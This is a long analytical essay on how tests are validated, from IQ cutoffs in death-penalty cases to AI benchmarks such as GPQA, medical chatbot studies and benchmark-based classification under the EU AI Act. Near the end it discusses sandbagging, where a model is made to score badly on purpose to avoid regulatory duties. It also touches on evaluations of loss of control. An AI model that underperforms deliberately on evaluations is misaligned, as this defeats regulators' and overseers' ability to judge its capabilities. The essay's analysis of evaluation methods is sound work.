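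Justice Samuel Alito's dissent made three objections that deserve an answer. The first was that the SEM differs between tests. On Hall's most recent test it was 2.16, which would put the 95% range for a score of 75 entirely above 70. He was right, so 75 is also a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. But a mistake at 70 could lead the state to execute a disabled person, which is much worse than the longer hearing that results from a mistake at 75.

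Alito also pointed out that a state may require defendants to prove that they are more likely than not to have a disability, and a score of 71 alone does not do that. But a defendant could use other evidence at a hearing to meet that standard. Suppose that severe difficulties in daily life are four times as common among people whose true score is 70 or below as among those just above it. Evidence of such difficulties would raise the chance that someone who scored 71 has a true score of 70 or below from about 1 in 3 to about 2 in 3. Alito considered this use of the evidence illegitimate because intellectual functioning and daily skills are separate conditions in the definition of disability, but if problems with the two tend to occur together, one is still evidence of the other.

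His best argument was that Hall had taken several tests. The Florida courts had considered scores of 71, 72, 73 and 80, which average 74. If the errors were independent, the SEM of the average would be 2.5/√4 = 1.25, and the chance of a true score of 70 or below would be less than one in 1,000. Kennedy answered only that combining scores is complicated and that a flawed test can give the same wrong result repeatedly.

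With an SEM of 2.5, four tests of the same person would seldom differ by as much as nine points, so the real errors were probably larger. A better estimate of the error uses how much the four scores varied, and it raises the chance to about 7%. The sentencing court had also excluded two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, and averaging helps only if the scores are a fair selection. In 2016 the Florida Supreme Court, after considering the other evidence, found that Hall was intellectually disabled and ordered a life sentence.

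American law still has no settled way to combine a person's IQ scores. Joseph Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, had five scores between 72 and 78. The trial court called his case close, looked at how he had managed in daily life, and found him intellectually disabled. Alabama appealed, and its lawyers suggested several methods to the Supreme Court, including using the median, the average or the highest score alone. In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the Court dismissed the case without choosing a method. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that all the parties agreed there was no single correct formula. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) reports that the dissenters thought the dismissal left lower courts without workable rules.

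### Tests that predict and tests that help

None of these cases shows that cognitive tests are useless. A widely cited 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31. The dispute is over how to correct for selective hiring. Researchers can measure job performance only in people who were hired. If employers hired mostly high scorers, the correlation will be lower among workers than among applicants, so reviewers adjust it upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had made large adjustments even for studies of existing workers whose employers had not used the test to select them.

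A test with the lower correlation is still useful to an employer. If test scores were unrelated to job performance, half of the applicants with above-average scores would be above-average workers. A correlation of 0.31 raises this to about 60%, and 0.51 would raise it to about 67%. An employer who hires hundreds of people a year would gain a good deal from that, although many individual predictions would be wrong.

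Christopher Berry's 2015 review of employment research found that cognitive tests predict performance somewhat less accurately for Black workers than for white workers, but that a single formula used for both groups more often overestimates Black workers' performance than underestimates it. This is evidence against the simplest charge of bias, that the tests underestimate Black workers, at least where supervisors' ratings are fair. It doesn't show that the same tests are a good way to decide a seven-year-old's school placement.

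Testing can also correct people's prejudices, as when Binet found children of normal ability in asylums. David Card and Laura Giuliano, two economists, studied a large Florida school district that had relied on parents and teachers to nominate children for its gifted programme. In 2005, without changing its standards for admission, the district began giving every second-grader a short nonverbal test and sending high scorers to a psychologist for a full IQ test. The economists reported in a 2016 paper that the share of poor children identified as gifted nearly tripled, the share of Hispanic children more than doubled, and the share of Black children rose by more than 70%. When the district cut back the screening to save money, the gains largely disappeared.

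These were IQ tests of the kind that Peckham had restricted in California, and Black and Hispanic children in Florida also had lower average scores. The main difference was in how the scores were used. A high score on the first test led to a second, more careful one, while a low score left the child in the ordinary class, where parents and teachers could still make a nomination. If the first test wrongly identified a child as qualified, a psychologist spent a few hours on an unnecessary second test. The district set a lower cutoff for poor children and those learning English, which allowed for some of the disadvantages that Sánchez had described. The test also replaced a procedure that was demonstrably missing qualified children.

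In related work on the same district, however, Card and Giuliano found that children who entered the separate gifted classes because of their IQ scores gained little in reading or mathematics. Schools filled spare places in these classes with the pupils below the IQ cut score who had done best on the previous year's achievement tests. Those pupils gained much more, especially if they were Black or Hispanic. Achievement tests were a better way than IQ tests to choose pupils who would benefit from the classes.

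## Exam-style AI benchmarks as evidence of expert competence

Many AI benchmarks are exams, and developers compare a model's score with those of human experts. A model that matches an expert's score does not necessarily have the expert's abilities. In science, assuming that it does mostly affects what people believe about AI, but in medicine this assumption can influence whether a chatbot advises patients.

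### How GPQA was made

The best-known science exam for AI models is GPQA, the "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark", which David Rein and colleagues published in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. The question writers had PhDs or were studying for them. A second expert in the same field tried to answer each question and suggested improvements, and a third tried the revised version. Then three people with similar training in other fields tried it, using the web and often spending more than half an hour. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* explains that a question was "Google-proof" if these skilled outsiders could not solve it.

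Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports in *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* that experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and non-experts 34%. Guessing would give 25%.

Rein and colleagues wanted the GPQA questions for research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Suppose two copies of a model argue for different answers to a chemistry question, and a historian has to choose between them. If non-experts who read the arguments choose correctly much more often than non-experts who see only the two answers, the arguments have helped them judge a question they could not have answered alone. This experiment needs questions that experts can answer reliably and non-experts can't look up. Rein and colleagues tested for both, but they did not test whether people who answer the questions correctly are good at research.

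Most published scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts tended to get right and outsiders tended to get wrong. Sources give different expert scores to compare models with. Artificial Analysis gives 65% for Diamond, although that figure comes from the wider GPQA set. LabIndex, an online index of benchmarks, lists 81.3% for Diamond itself. That is probably too high, because the makers selected the Diamond questions partly on whether these same experts had answered them correctly. OpenAI recruited other people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and uses an expert baseline of 70%. A model that scored 75% would be above two of these baselines and below the third.

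### From 39% to 96%

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported in 2024 that o1 was the first model to beat the experts the company had recruited. Two years after GPQA's release, OpenAI reported a score of 92% for GPT-5.2, and Artificial Analysis now puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Developers have mostly reported their scores accurately. Epoch AI, a research group, ran GPQA itself on models released between 2023 and 2025, and its results were close to most developers' figures.

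Saturation is the point at which leading models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. GPQA has reached it. The three highest results that Artificial Analysis lists run from 95.3% to 96.3%, a difference of about two questions. If we treat the 198 questions as a sample of all the questions the makers might have written, the standard error of a score of 95% is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 198) = 0.015,

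which gives a margin of about three percentage points either way. A different set of 198 questions could easily put the leading models in a different order. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* says the company no longer runs the test on new models, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated".

Mistakes in the questions also matter more when scores are close to the maximum. LabIndex cites an estimate that 5% to 10% of the questions are invalid, which would limit even a perfect scientist to about 95%. The best models now score slightly above this. Either fewer questions are faulty than the estimate suggests, or the models are matching the answer key on some questions where the key is wrong, which does not show scientific skill.

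A saturated benchmark still shows that a model can do nearly all the tasks in it, but it can't show which of two leading models is better or whether next year's model improves on them. People sometimes keep using saturated benchmarks anyway. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of offensive output. By 2023 it could not distinguish between several versions of GPT, but it remained in wide use after 2024.

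### Contamination

A high score can also come from contamination, which means that a model's training data included the benchmark's questions or close copies of them. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Someone posts a question and its answer on a forum, and a developer later collects the forum along with the rest of the web. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the others right, then

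score = m + (1 − m) × a.

A model that has memorised 30% of the questions and can solve 60% of the rest will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. It will appear better than an uncontaminated model that can solve 68% of them.

One way to look for contamination is to compare a model's results on old and new questions. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes how Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did this for GPT-4 with problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy ones added later. Researchers found a smaller effect when they wrote new problems like those in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, but models still did significantly worse on the new problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) concludes that contamination had probably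 helped to raise GSM8K scores over the years.

Bean and Kearns's team also describe a slower process that doesn't require leaked answers. If developers repeatedly try methods and keep the ones that raise the score on a popular benchmark, they will end up with methods that suit that benchmark in particular. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and removing the questions from the training data would not prevent it.

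The usual remedy is a held-out benchmark, whose tasks the makers keep private. Makers of public benchmarks can put a unique marker in the file so that developers can find the file and leave it out of training. Outsiders can seldom check whether developers have left it out. Roig cites a 2024 survey of 30 prominent models, in which developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only nine.

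GPQA's questions have been available since 2023, so some contamination of training data is likely. It probably doesn't explain most of the rise in scores, because, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out, models that do well on GPQA also do well on other graduate-level tests, where memorising GPQA's answers would not help.

### Does a high scorer reason like a scientist?

Salaudeen and colleagues wrote their guide for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). They suggest asking three questions about any claim based on a benchmark. What exactly is the claim? What did the developers test? Do the two match? To answer the last question, they consider whether the test covers all the relevant cases, agrees with an established standard, measures the intended construct and generalises to other settings, and what happens when people act on the result. They applied this to three claims that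 people make about models with high GPQA scores:

| Claim | Verdict | What more it would need |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Mostly supported | Guidance on how to interpret the scores |
| The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | More evidence needed | Other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and open-ended questions |
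| The model has general graduate-level reasoning ability | Largely unsupported | More kinds of reasoning, comparison with other tests, and results outside science |

Salaudeen and colleagues call these ratings subjective, but the ratings seem right. "It reasons like a scientist" goes well beyond the first claim. A chemist has to decide which problem is worth a year's work, design an experiment, and work out whether a strange result is a discovery or contamination. GPQA supplies the problem and four possible answers, one of which is correct. It therefore tests only part of the scientific work that the claim covers.

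An exam is better evidence about a person than about an AI model, so universities' reliance on exams does not by itself justify using them to judge models. A student who passes graduate chemistry has usually also spent years in a laboratory, so the mark predicts skills that the exam never tested. A model may have learned chemistry almost entirely from text, so researchers have to check again whether exam marks predict practical skill in models.

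OpenAI's next science benchmark, *FrontierScience* (2026), was a step towards doing that. It has a set of olympiad questions and a set of research tasks, and graders mark the research tasks against a detailed rubric that covers the steps as well as the final answer. GPT-5.2, which had scored 92% on GPQA, got 77% on the olympiad set and 25% on the research set. These percentages are not on a common scale, and we would need scientists' scores on the same tasks to know how far the model was from an expert. Still, they show that a model can score above 90% on GPQA and fail most of a set of research tasks.

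Models have improved a great deal since then, and AI systems have now proved some famous open theorems. These proofs are much better evidence of research ability than any GPQA score, because experts can examine the research itself. OpenAI cautioned in 2024 that o1's GPQA result did not make the model more capable than a PhD in all respects.

From the New World makes a stronger criticism, that GPQA doesn't test reasoning, only the ability to retrieve information that ordinary search engines can't. The outsiders' failures can't settle this, since a biology question that defeats a physicist may require either difficult reasoning or a fact that is hard to find. But models that OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering did much better than earlier ones, which suggests that many of the questions need more than recall. The score probably reflects both knowledge and reasoning, but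 the total doesn't show how much of each.

Traditional benchmarks are text-only, easy to grade, quick to complete and within the reach of human experts. In its article, Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these features to get better evidence. For example, evaluators could use the methods professionals already use to judge each other. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. An AI system could also submit a law review article or compete for a best-paper award at a conference. Such evaluations are slower and more expensive than marking multiple-choice answers, but they test something closer to the competence being claimed.

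### What other benchmarks measure

GPQA is more carefully made than most benchmarks. For their 2025 review, Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences for benchmarks of language models. An AI model removed clearly irrelevant papers, and 29 experts went through the rest, which left 445 benchmarks. The experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded.

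About 78% of the papers defined the quality they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or gave any estimate of uncertainty when comparing models, so readers often could not tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance. About 53% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

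Many benchmark makers also used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and Kearns's team give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles large numbers.

The review mostly shows what authors wrote down, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never defended it. The reviewers' judgments were also somewhat subjective, and two people reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. But it shows that about half of these authors left validity for someone else to establish, which was also Judge Peckham's complaint about California's IQ tests.

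In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 meant to measure aspects of safety such as bias and refusing harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks because they were saturated and four because the required answer format distorted the rankings. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models.

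The reasoning is the same as in Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety test example. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models in much the same order, and they should agree less with a benchmark that measures something else. The capability benchmarks met only the first expectation. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other, but they often agreed just as well with knowledge benchmarks. Safety benchmarks often failed to meet even the first. Pairs that were both meant to measure bias, or both meant to measure refusal, sometimes had correlations near or below zero.

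One benchmark of bias, BBQ, seems to measure reasoning. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it misreads the passage. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, but a company could raise it by improving the model's reading comprehension without making the model less prejudiced.

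Scoring format also affected the rankings. Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another AI model, tended to produce similar rankings. In a joint analysis, sharing a format predicted this agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject.

However, the agreement between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks does not prove that they measure the same thing. Among children aged five to twelve, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Benchmark scores may similarly rise together because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. They also point out that safety may have several legitimate parts that need not correlate, so weak agreement is not always a fault. Their results are a good reason to distrust a benchmark's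 label, but finding out what it measures usually requires looking at the questions, as they did with BBQ.

### Medical exams and members of the public

MedQA, the best-known exam-style benchmark in medicine, uses multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The pass mark is about 60%, which leading models exceeded years ago. But a hospital or health service that wants to give the public a medical chatbot needs to know what happens when ordinary people use one.

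Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also worked with Payne and colleagues on *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. In one, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

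The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
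|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Much of the models' knowledge went unused for two reasons. First, participants often left out important details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. Second, participants failed to use good suggestions. The models mentioned about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants listed about 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct,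 so they did hardly better than someone picking from the model's suggestions at random. Some of the advice was also inconsistent. For example, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in almost the same words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Choosing the right action is perhaps more important than naming the condition, because someone with a brain haemorrhage needs to get to hospital whether or not they know what it is called. The models were much worse at choosing an action than at naming conditions, averaging 56.3% even on their own, and the chatbots made no detectable difference to what people chose.

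The researchers then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the matching questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. They also had another AI model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their success rate in a scenario did not reliably predict that of real people.

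This last comparison is imprecise because it uses only ten scenarios per model, and the data are compatible with a moderate relationship. Three models are also too few to show whether the model with the best exam score would help the public most. The experiment does show that nobody could have estimated from the exam score how many people would get the right answer.

Bean and colleagues concluded that none of the three models was ready for direct patient care. That was reasonable for those models, although participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, and people who are really ill may try harder or be more confused. The data are from August to October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best ones. A newer model may prompt users for missing symptoms and give more firmly worded advice. Bean and colleagues could not say whether better models would close the gap, and only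 another experiment with real users would settle that.

Newer studies test more than exam knowledge. Artificial Analysis lists HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with 5,000 health conversations that graders mark against rubrics written by doctors. In a Microsoft study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, the company's AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it reports 80% for the system and 47% for the doctors.

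Microsoft's figures are good evidence that the system can work out what it needs to know, which GPT-4o and the others often failed to do. They give much stronger support than a licensing exam would for using the system to suggest diagnoses to a doctor. But a simulated case supplies the information that the system asks for. A frightened person at home may misunderstand the question, forget a symptom or ignore the answer, and the figures do not include those failures.

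### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah let a company called Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Politico reported that month that the pilot covered about 190 common drugs and excluded pain medication, ADHD medication and injections. Doctronic had given the state a comparison of its system with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases, in which their treatment plans matched 99.2% of the time.

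This evidence was closer to medical practice than an exam score, but it came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. Urgent-care patients have a new problem, while patients who want a renewal have usually taken the drug for months, and a doctor has already chosen it. Most renewals are therefore easier than most urgent-care decisions. The danger is in the few that a doctor would refuse, for example because the patient's kidney function has worsened since the last prescription.

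A high rate of agreement is weak evidence that a system will catch the few renewals doctors would refuse. Suppose that doctors would approve 98 of every 100 renewals. A system that approved every request would agree with them 98% of the time and miss every patient who should not get the drug. The state needed to know how many of the unsuitable renewals the system would catch, and it could not learn this from the urgent-care comparison.

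Utah did require more evidence as the pilot went on. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system could handle that class alone. This tests the right task on the right patients, but 250 is a small number for rare mistakes. If 2% of requests are unsuitable, a doctor will see only about five of them. Even if the doctors find no mistakes at all, the true rate could plausibly be as high as

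3 / 250 = 1.2%,

or 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals. That might still be acceptable. Doctors also renew prescriptions they should not, and some patients stop taking their medicine while they wait for an appointment. To judge the pilot, Utah would have to compare the system's mistakes with the harm from both.

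## Benchmarks in the EU's classification of AI models

Utah had to judge one AI system doing one job. The European Union's AI Act also covers general-purpose models, which can write code, answer medical questions and do many other things, so regulators cannot check every use. The Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and benchmark scores are one way to decide which models qualify.

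### Which models carry systemic risk

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from very capable general-purpose models and can spread widely. The risk may arise because the models reach so many people, or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators evaluate with suitable methods "including indicators and benchmarks". The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation is

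training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words or parts of words that it processes in training. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold.

The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria in *Annex XIII* of the EU AI Act include the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. They also include benchmarks, as Vanschoren (2025) notes in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*.

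*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the Article 51 condition, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. If the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission must publish a list of the models classified as posing systemic risk.

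Developers of these models must evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

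*Recital 111* of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These models therefore act as a norm group, and the standard rises as they improve, so a model could drop out of the class without changing. This is odd for a law about risk, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after better models appear. The compute threshold has the opposite problem because it stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission changes it, and so covers more models as developers gain computing power.

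It is unclear whether the Commission has ever classified a model on capability rather than compute. Some websites report that it did so in May 2026, but this is unconfirmed. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions no designated model, although that doesn't rule one out. In February, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported that the Commission had given low priority to the criteria for designating models, according to an internal document. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's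 first requests for information*.

### One score from several benchmarks

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, released six studies by outside experts on how to apply these rules. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), suggested combining several research benchmarks into a single score. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

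Hobbhahn and colleagues looked for benchmarks that researchers widely accept, that anyone can download, and that cost less than about $1,000 to run. The benchmarks also had to test general abilities and not be saturated. Nothing in these criteria required evidence that the scores predict harm. They proposed six benchmarks and worked through an example with four:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each
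- GPQA Diamond, the difficult science questions
- level 5 of MATH, the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark
- HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

To combine the results, they used principal components analysis, a method for summarising many related measurements with a few numbers. The score is

score = Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ,

where xᵢ is the model's result on benchmark i, mᵢ is the average result of all the models, sᵢ is the standard deviation of their results, and wᵢ is the weight. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation puts every benchmark on the same scale. The analysis then finds the weights that spread the models' combined scores out as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. (Without this limit, larger weights would always give a wider spread.) If models that are good at mathematics are usually good at programming too, adding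 the two results separates strong models from weak ones.

This weighted sum is called the first principal component. In the example with 33 models, it accounted for 69% of the variation in the standardised results. If the four benchmarks had been unrelated, it would have accounted for only a little over 25%, so models that did well on one tended to do well on the others. The weights were nearly equal, each between 23% and 26% of the total.

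A regulator would then choose a reference model and use its score as the threshold. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reached that score, including GPT-4o itself. These are five of the 33:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
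| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.2% | 44.4% | 52.1% | 87.8% | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |

Mistral Large missed the threshold by 0.05. Four more correct answers on GPQA's 198 questions would have put it over, a difference well within the benchmark's margin of error. Florida's IQ cutoff had the same problem, because it treated a score of 71 as clearly different from 70.

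The choice of benchmarks can also change which models pass the threshold. Without MMLU-Pro, the average of the other three results is 60.6% for GPT-4o and 61.4% for both Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini. The latter two would then pass, although GPT-4o mini is a smaller and cheaper version of the reference model.

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how much the ranking changed when they removed one of the four benchmarks, and concluded that the method was robust enough for practical use. Their rank correlations imply that removing any one benchmark reversed the order of only 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs of models. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable. But a regulator with a cut score cares mostly about the few models near it, and those can still cross it when a benchmark is removed.

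Hobbhahn and colleagues also described their data as a mock example with known errors. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. To save money, the researchers suggested testing models in stages, with no further tests for models that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek-R1's faulty result was 50%, so the same fault in a real test could have exempted it immediately.

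### Who chooses the weights?

Weights can change the result even when every test works properly. Suppose that models A and B take a mathematics benchmark and a biology benchmark, and the threshold is 72:

| Model | Mathematics | Biology | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 78 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 71.5 |

Equal weights select only B for examination, while weights of 0.7 on mathematics and 0.3 on the other benchmark select only A. Regulators worried about biological weapons would probably want to examine B, which the heavier weight on mathematics would exclude. If they are worried about automated AI research, they may care more about A. They could include both by examining any model that scores at least 72 on either benchmark.

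Principal components analysis sets the weights for the regulator, but it gives more weight to benchmarks that correlate strongly with the others, regardless of risk. Suppose a basket contains two mathematics benchmarks that correlate 0.8 with each other, and a biology benchmark that correlates 0.2 with each of them. Mathematics then gets about 82% of the weight and biology 18%. Adding another mathematics benchmark would reduce biology's share further, even though the danger from biology had not changed. So whoever selects the benchmarks largely determines the weights.

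Hobbhahn and colleagues knew that the choice of benchmarks mattered. They recommended a diverse basket, an expert group to oversee it, and a review every six months to replace saturated benchmarks and move the threshold. They also offered a simpler version in which the regulator sets the weights by what it thinks is important. That version seems better for a legal decision, because the near-equal weights in the example mean the analysis adds little accuracy over a plain average, and a developer who disagrees with a weight could at least ask the regulator to justify it.

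A developer that wants to avoid the extra duties also has a reason to make its model score badly on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Binet had expected something similar from parents who wanted a free place in an institution for their child. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that developers would hesitate to sandbag because customers read the same scores, and proposed that a regulator's own result should override the developer's if it was substantially better. But concern for reputation may not be enough, because a developer could advertise the result of an elaborate setup and send the regulator a lower one from a basic setup.

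### The general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that every mark reflected both a general ability, which he called *g*, and an ability specific to the subject. To estimate *g*, he developed factor analysis, which is closely related to principal components analysis. Hobbhahn and colleagues reason in much the same way when they interpret their first component as "general capabilities".

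Stephen Jay Gould, the critic of the Army tests, objected in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that psychologists had mistaken a statistical summary for a real thing in the head. Any set of measurements that rise together, for whatever reason, will have a strong first component. Gould's examples included his own age, the population of Mexico and the price of Swiss cheese. A single number could summarise most of their variation over ten years, but they have no common cause.

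Gould was right that the mathematics can't show that *g* exists. The correlations still need an explanation, and a general ability is one of several candidates. For AI models, another candidate is the general improvement from one generation to the next, which could produce a strong first component even if the models have no single underlying faculty.

The number of components also depends on which models and benchmarks researchers analyse. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study of language models found three underlying abilities, another found a single general one, and Epoch AI found two. The blog attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the available models and narrow selections of benchmarks. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring four areas of ability, such as logical reasoning, before combining them. A regulator could then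 at least identify a model that was weak overall but very strong in one area.

A regulator can rank models by their combined score without believing in a general ability, but it must believe that the ranking will hold for abilities the benchmarks don't test, because a model's answers to benchmarks such as HumanEval are not themselves the concern. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite evidence, including a study of image classifiers, that models tend to rank similarly across benchmarks. This makes it fairly likely that a high scorer will be good at many other tasks. It is much weaker evidence about harmful behaviour, since Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks often ranked models quite differently even when they supposedly measured the same thing.

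### Capability is not the same as risk

According to Recital 111, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Vanschoren, who also worked on the principal components proposal, questioned this link in his Joint Research Centre companion study on safety benchmarks. A less capable model may help with a cyberattack more readily than a highly capable one with good safeguards. Vanschoren therefore recommended two triggers for classification, one for general capability and one for harmful tendencies that safety benchmarks reveal.

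Safety tests are expensive, so Vanschoren suggested giving every model a cheap capability screen with some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that passed the capability threshold, or that developers intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take more demanding tests. This resembles the Florida school district's screening for gifted children, where a high score on a short test led to a full examination. In both cases, missing a child or a model is a more serious error than a false alarm, which is a reason to set the first threshold low. But a false alarm has more serious consequences under the AI Act than in Florida if classification itself brings the legal duties, so Vanschoren's second stage would ideally come before classification.

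The tests for that second stage vary in maturity. Vanschoren considered cybersecurity benchmarks quite mature, but said those for harmful manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. The main example for loss of control was a measure by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of the length of tasks an AI agent can complete with 50% reliability. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The measure shows how much an agent can do alone, but not whether it would try to escape control.

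Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, counted how many benchmark questions addressed the concerns in the Act's Code of Practice, which gives developers guidance on their duties. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, BBQ and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers used the sample to choose an AI model that labelled the full set. A question could belong to several categories:

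| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
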